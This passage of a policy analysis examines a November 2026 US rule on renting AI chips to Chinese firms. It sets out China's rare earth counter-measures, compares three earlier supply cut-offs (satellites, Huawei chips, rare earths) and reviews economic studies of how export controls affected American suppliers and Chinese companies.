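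Rented chips are the main exception, because a customer can lose access to them immediately. But until November 2026, the US government had never threatened to cut off that access in a negotiation.

To reduce its own dependence on Chinese rare earths, the United States has invested in MP Materials, which runs the country's only active rare earth mine, and in USA Rare Earth. In June 2026 Beijing put both companies and eight others on its export control list and barred 46 American companies from government procurement (Seth, *US-China rare earth clash 2.0?*, 2026; China Money Network, *China Counters US Export Controls on Rare Earth and Defense Firms*, 2026). Chinese exporters may no longer ship goods with both civilian and military uses to the ten listed companies. Beijing was responding to a Pentagon decision to add more Chinese companies to a blacklist, and *China moves against US rare earth,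 defence firms in 'calibrated' response* (Kok, 2026) presents the measures as deliberately limited.

China is increasingly targeting named companies. Sinolytics, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, counted 39 entries on China's export control and watch lists in January 2026 and 136 in June. Of the June entries, 80 were Japanese organisations. Beijing can therefore answer an American chip rule by hurting a few chosen companies instead of stopping all rare earth exports, which would give every foreign buyer a reason to look for other suppliers.

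### The November rule as a bargaining counter

Washington didn't trade the rental rule for anything before issuing it. The Commerce Department published it on the day Trump left for Asia, as Tang notes, and it took effect on the day he met Xi in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the meeting left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. China's official account of the meeting did not mention chip controls or rare earths.

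Beijing's public response leaves room for a deal. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesman who said the rule ran counter to the two sides' common understandings and promised "necessary steps". According to Global Times, the Commerce Ministry threatened to act if Washington insisted "on going its own way", but said it hoped for consultation. Neither ministry named a measure or a date.

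Washington could repeat the subsidiaries exchange by offering to suspend the rule, or to grant some licences, in return for more rare earths. The timing could encourage such a deal. CNA's *Five takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi in Washington* (2026) notes that the truce was extended only briefly. It expires on 10 January 2027, and owners who already rent chips to Chinese companies have until 17 February to get licences. Trump and Xi are expected to meet before both deadlines, at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

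Such an offer would test chip leverage better than any exchange so far. Beijing has mostly refused the H200, but it has defended rentals, and Chinese developers clearly want them. If Beijing still conceded nothing in return for rentals, that would suggest it thinks domestic chips can fill the gap or that it values rare earths more than faster progress in AI. A deal would also have drawbacks for Washington, because Chinese firms would regain access to the chips and the chips' owners would learn that American rules on rentals can disappear after a few months.

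### Three earlier cut-offs

In the cases below, a dominant supplier cut off buyers who depended on it. The satellite shares come from *The Economist* in 2008, and the extra cost of Huawei's chips comes from a 2024 *Financial Times* report.

| Case | Time to a substitute | Cost and quality | Supplier's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| American satellites, 1999 | 6 years for a European one, about 9 for a reliable Chinese one | similar quality from Europe, extra cost not public | US market share fell from 83 to 50 percent |
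| Advanced chips for Huawei, 2020 | 3 years | 40–50 percent dearer than TSMC's, on an older process | TSMC lost about 14 percent of its revenue but soon replaced it |
| Chinese rare earths, 2010 | 2–3 years | prices rose as much as tenfold at first; few heavy rare earths | China's share of mining fell from about 97 to 70 percent |

**Satellites.** Congress moved commercial satellites onto the list of military goods from March 1999, after two American makers, Hughes and Loral, gave China technical advice on failures of Chinese rockets carrying their satellites. From then on, China in practice couldn't buy American satellites or launch foreign ones that contained restricted American parts. The French company Alcatel built a satellite without those parts, and a Chinese rocket launched it for a Hong Kong operator in 2005. The first satellite built to China's own large design failed in 2006 because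 its solar panels didn't open, and another, built for Nigeria, failed in 2008.

The rules probably caused only part of the fall in America's share. Demand for communications satellites also collapsed after the telecoms boom, and the world orders so few large satellites that a handful of contracts can change the shares. Alcatel's satellites were also less independent of American parts than they seemed. In 2013 American investigators found that a US company had supplied restricted chips for some of them, and Alcatel's successor stopped selling the satellites.

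Chinese AI companies have no foreign alternative comparable to what Alcatel offered satellite buyers. No European or Japanese company sells an AI chip close to Nvidia's, and the Taiwanese and South Korean manufacturers that could make one largely follow American rules. Delays also matter more for chips than for satellites. A substitute satellite that came six years late was still useful because communications satellites work for about 15 years and their technology changes slowly, whereas an AI chip that is six years late is about three Nvidia generations behind.

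The satellite case is a better guide to the effect on third countries. A data centre owner in Malaysia who has to report on every tenant may start to prefer equipment without American parts, as satellite operators did. For now, that preference would have little effect because Chinese suppliers have few chips to export.

In May 2019, the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which meant suppliers needed a licence to sell to it. The decisive step was extending the restrictions in 2020 to foreign factories that used American equipment. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. Huawei's revenue fell by 29 percent in 2021, partly because it had sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand.

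In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a processor made by SMIC. The chip used a 7-nanometre-class process, which was less advanced than the 5-nanometre process TSMC had used for the chip's 2020 predecessor. Chinese customers bought the phone in large numbers anyway, and by 2024 Huawei's revenue had almost returned to its 2020 level.

This is the closest precedent because Ascend chips have the same designer and factory, and the factory lacks the same machines. It suggests that Huawei can survive a cut-off and sell a weaker product at home. But a phone buyer also pays for the camera, the screen and the brand, whereas a developer training a model mostly needs computing power. Phone processors are also smaller and need no high-bandwidth memory, so the manufacturing problem Huawei solved in three years was easier than the one it faces now.

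TSMC's experience is a better guide to the present than the satellite makers'. Other customers quickly took the capacity that Huawei had used, and TSMC kept growing. Nvidia and the owners of rented chips are in a similar position while demand exceeds supply. Huawei had spent about $11 billion a year with American suppliers before the ban, and those with fewer alternative customers had more to lose.

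China cut its annual export quota for rare earths by 40 percent in 2010, to about 30,000 tonnes. It also briefly stopped shipments to Japan during a dispute over the Senkaku Islands, though it denied imposing an embargo. In response, Japan invested $250 million in Lynas, an Australian mining company, whose processing plant in Malaysia began production around the end of 2012. Manufacturers also learned to use less of the metals.

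China lost much of its share of rare earth mining but kept the harder work of refining. An earlier owner of the American mine at Mountain Pass went bankrupt in 2015, after prices fell. The mine reopened in 2017 and produced about 15 percent of the world's rare earth oxide by 2020, but it sent most of its output to China for processing, according to *Systemic Trade Risk Suppresses Comparative Advantage in Rare Earth Dependent Industries*. Fifteen years after the dispute with Japan, China could still use rare earths to put pressure on the United States.

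This is the most encouraging of the three cases for American chip controls. It suggests that a supplier can keep its leverage for a long time if rivals replace only the easier steps in production. In AI chips, China has mastered design but still struggles with memory and needs imported machines. Cheap Chinese supplies ruined rival mines because their owners needed a profit, but cheap Nvidia chips can't easily ruin Huawei while Beijing guarantees it orders. Another difference is that Chinese chipmakers have to catch up with a product that improves every year or two, while a neodymium buyer only needs to find a second source, because refined neodymium from Australia does the same job as neodymium from China.

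### The cost to American suppliers

Economists have measured the effects of export controls on many more companies. Most of their studies use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares changes at affected companies with changes at similar unaffected ones over the same years. If affected suppliers' sales fell by 5 percent while similar unaffected suppliers' sales rose by 4 percent, the estimated effect would be a fall of about 9 percent.

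*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a New York Fed study, linked Chinese organisations on three American control lists to their American suppliers. When the government listed a customer, the supplier's share price fell 2.5 percent relative to what the market's movements would predict. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and all 156 together lost $130 billion.

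*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the study, reports that over the next three years affected suppliers' revenue was 8.6 percent lower than that of comparable exporters, and they had 7.1 percent fewer employees. Their investment did not clearly fall. They also dropped Chinese customers that the government had not listed, with these terminations rising by 50 to 75 percent, and formed at least 60 percent fewer new Chinese relationships. The suppliers may have feared that other Chinese companies would pass goods on to the listed ones. Nvidia's sellers similarly refused in November 2026 to supply any neocloud with Chinese tenants.

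The suppliers did not find enough new customers to replace the ones they lost. The comparison with AI chips is weakest here, because chips that owners can't rent to ByteDance are already going to other users. Losing sales also doesn't always reduce research. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites Andreas Schumacher's study of thirty companies, which found no harm to innovation from American chip controls.

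Listed Chinese companies adapted better than their American suppliers, at least in the number of their business relationships. They replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones, so their total hardly changed, and they bought more from foreign companies not covered by the American rules. The data count suppliers but don't measure the quality of their goods, so a company that replaced Nvidia with a much weaker Chinese chipmaker would appear to have found a full substitute.

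### The cost to Chinese companies and their response

Sales figures suggest that many companies on the Entity List did suffer. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compared 149 Chinese companies on the list with similar companies not on it between 2012 and 2024. Listing reduced revenue by 58 percent, employment by 33 percent and total assets by 36 percent. It had no significant effect on solvency, so the companies generally shrank without failing.

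These are large effects, but the sample covers only about an eighth of the 1,227 listed Chinese companies, because the others lacked enough financial data. The average company in the sample had revenue of about 700 million yuan ($100 million) before listing. Tencent's revenue is roughly a thousand times that, and it has many businesses that need no AI chips. A small AI developer such as Moonshot is more comparable to the sampled companies, although losing rented chips would not cut it off from other American goods, as a listing would.

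Controls can also encourage the research that eventually replaces the banned goods. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines a 2007 American rule on exporting goods with military uses to China. The government drafted a list of 77 product categories and then removed 18, so companies that had imported the removed products were a natural comparison group for those that had imported the restricted ones.

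| Outcome up to 2013 | Change relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|
| Imports of restricted goods from the United States | −89.5% |
| Imports of restricted goods from all countries | −55.4% |
| Research spending | +49.1% |
| Patent applications | +41.3% |
| Chinese suppliers' patent applications for related technology | +361% |
| Sales | −3.4% |

The 361 percent increase looks large because suppliers had filed very few related patents before the rule. It amounts to 0.07 more applications per supplier each year, or about one for every 14 suppliers. The evidence on research spending is weaker than the evidence on patents, because the spending result was no longer statistically significant when Liu and colleagues matched companies more closely on size, growth and earlier research.

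Still, AI chip controls could easily prompt a larger increase in Chinese research than the 2007 rule did. That rule affected ordinary companies for which the banned goods were one input among many, and Beijing was not yet spending tens of billions of dollars a year on a domestic chip industry. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* found that publicly traded Chinese manufacturers raised their research spending relative to their size by about 17 percent in the year after the United States put them on an export restriction list. Government subsidies explained part of the increase, which was larger among state-owned companies, whereas private companies accounted for most of the response to the 2007 rule. But some companies on the list patented less because they had relied on American co-inventors.

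Patents are a poor measure of whether a company can make the banned product. CXMT, for example, knows how to make advanced memory but still can't make it reliably. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra research led to lasting productivity gains.

Chinese research also depends less on foreign science than before. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) matched scientific phrases in 6.4 million Chinese patents to 38 million research papers to trace which countries the ideas came from. The growing self-reliance it found weakens the case for restricting the flow of American science. This finding has little bearing on chips, because Chinese engineers can learn from published papers without permission but can't get lithography machines that way.

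*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) concludes that export controls have rarely stopped technology from spreading in the long run and that there is little evidence the gap in chip performance will last. It also cites an estimate that Huawei's production capacity would fall from 5.3 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2.2 percent in 2027. Both claims can be true, because Huawei could design chips that come closer to Nvidia's each year and still make a shrinking share of the world's computing power.
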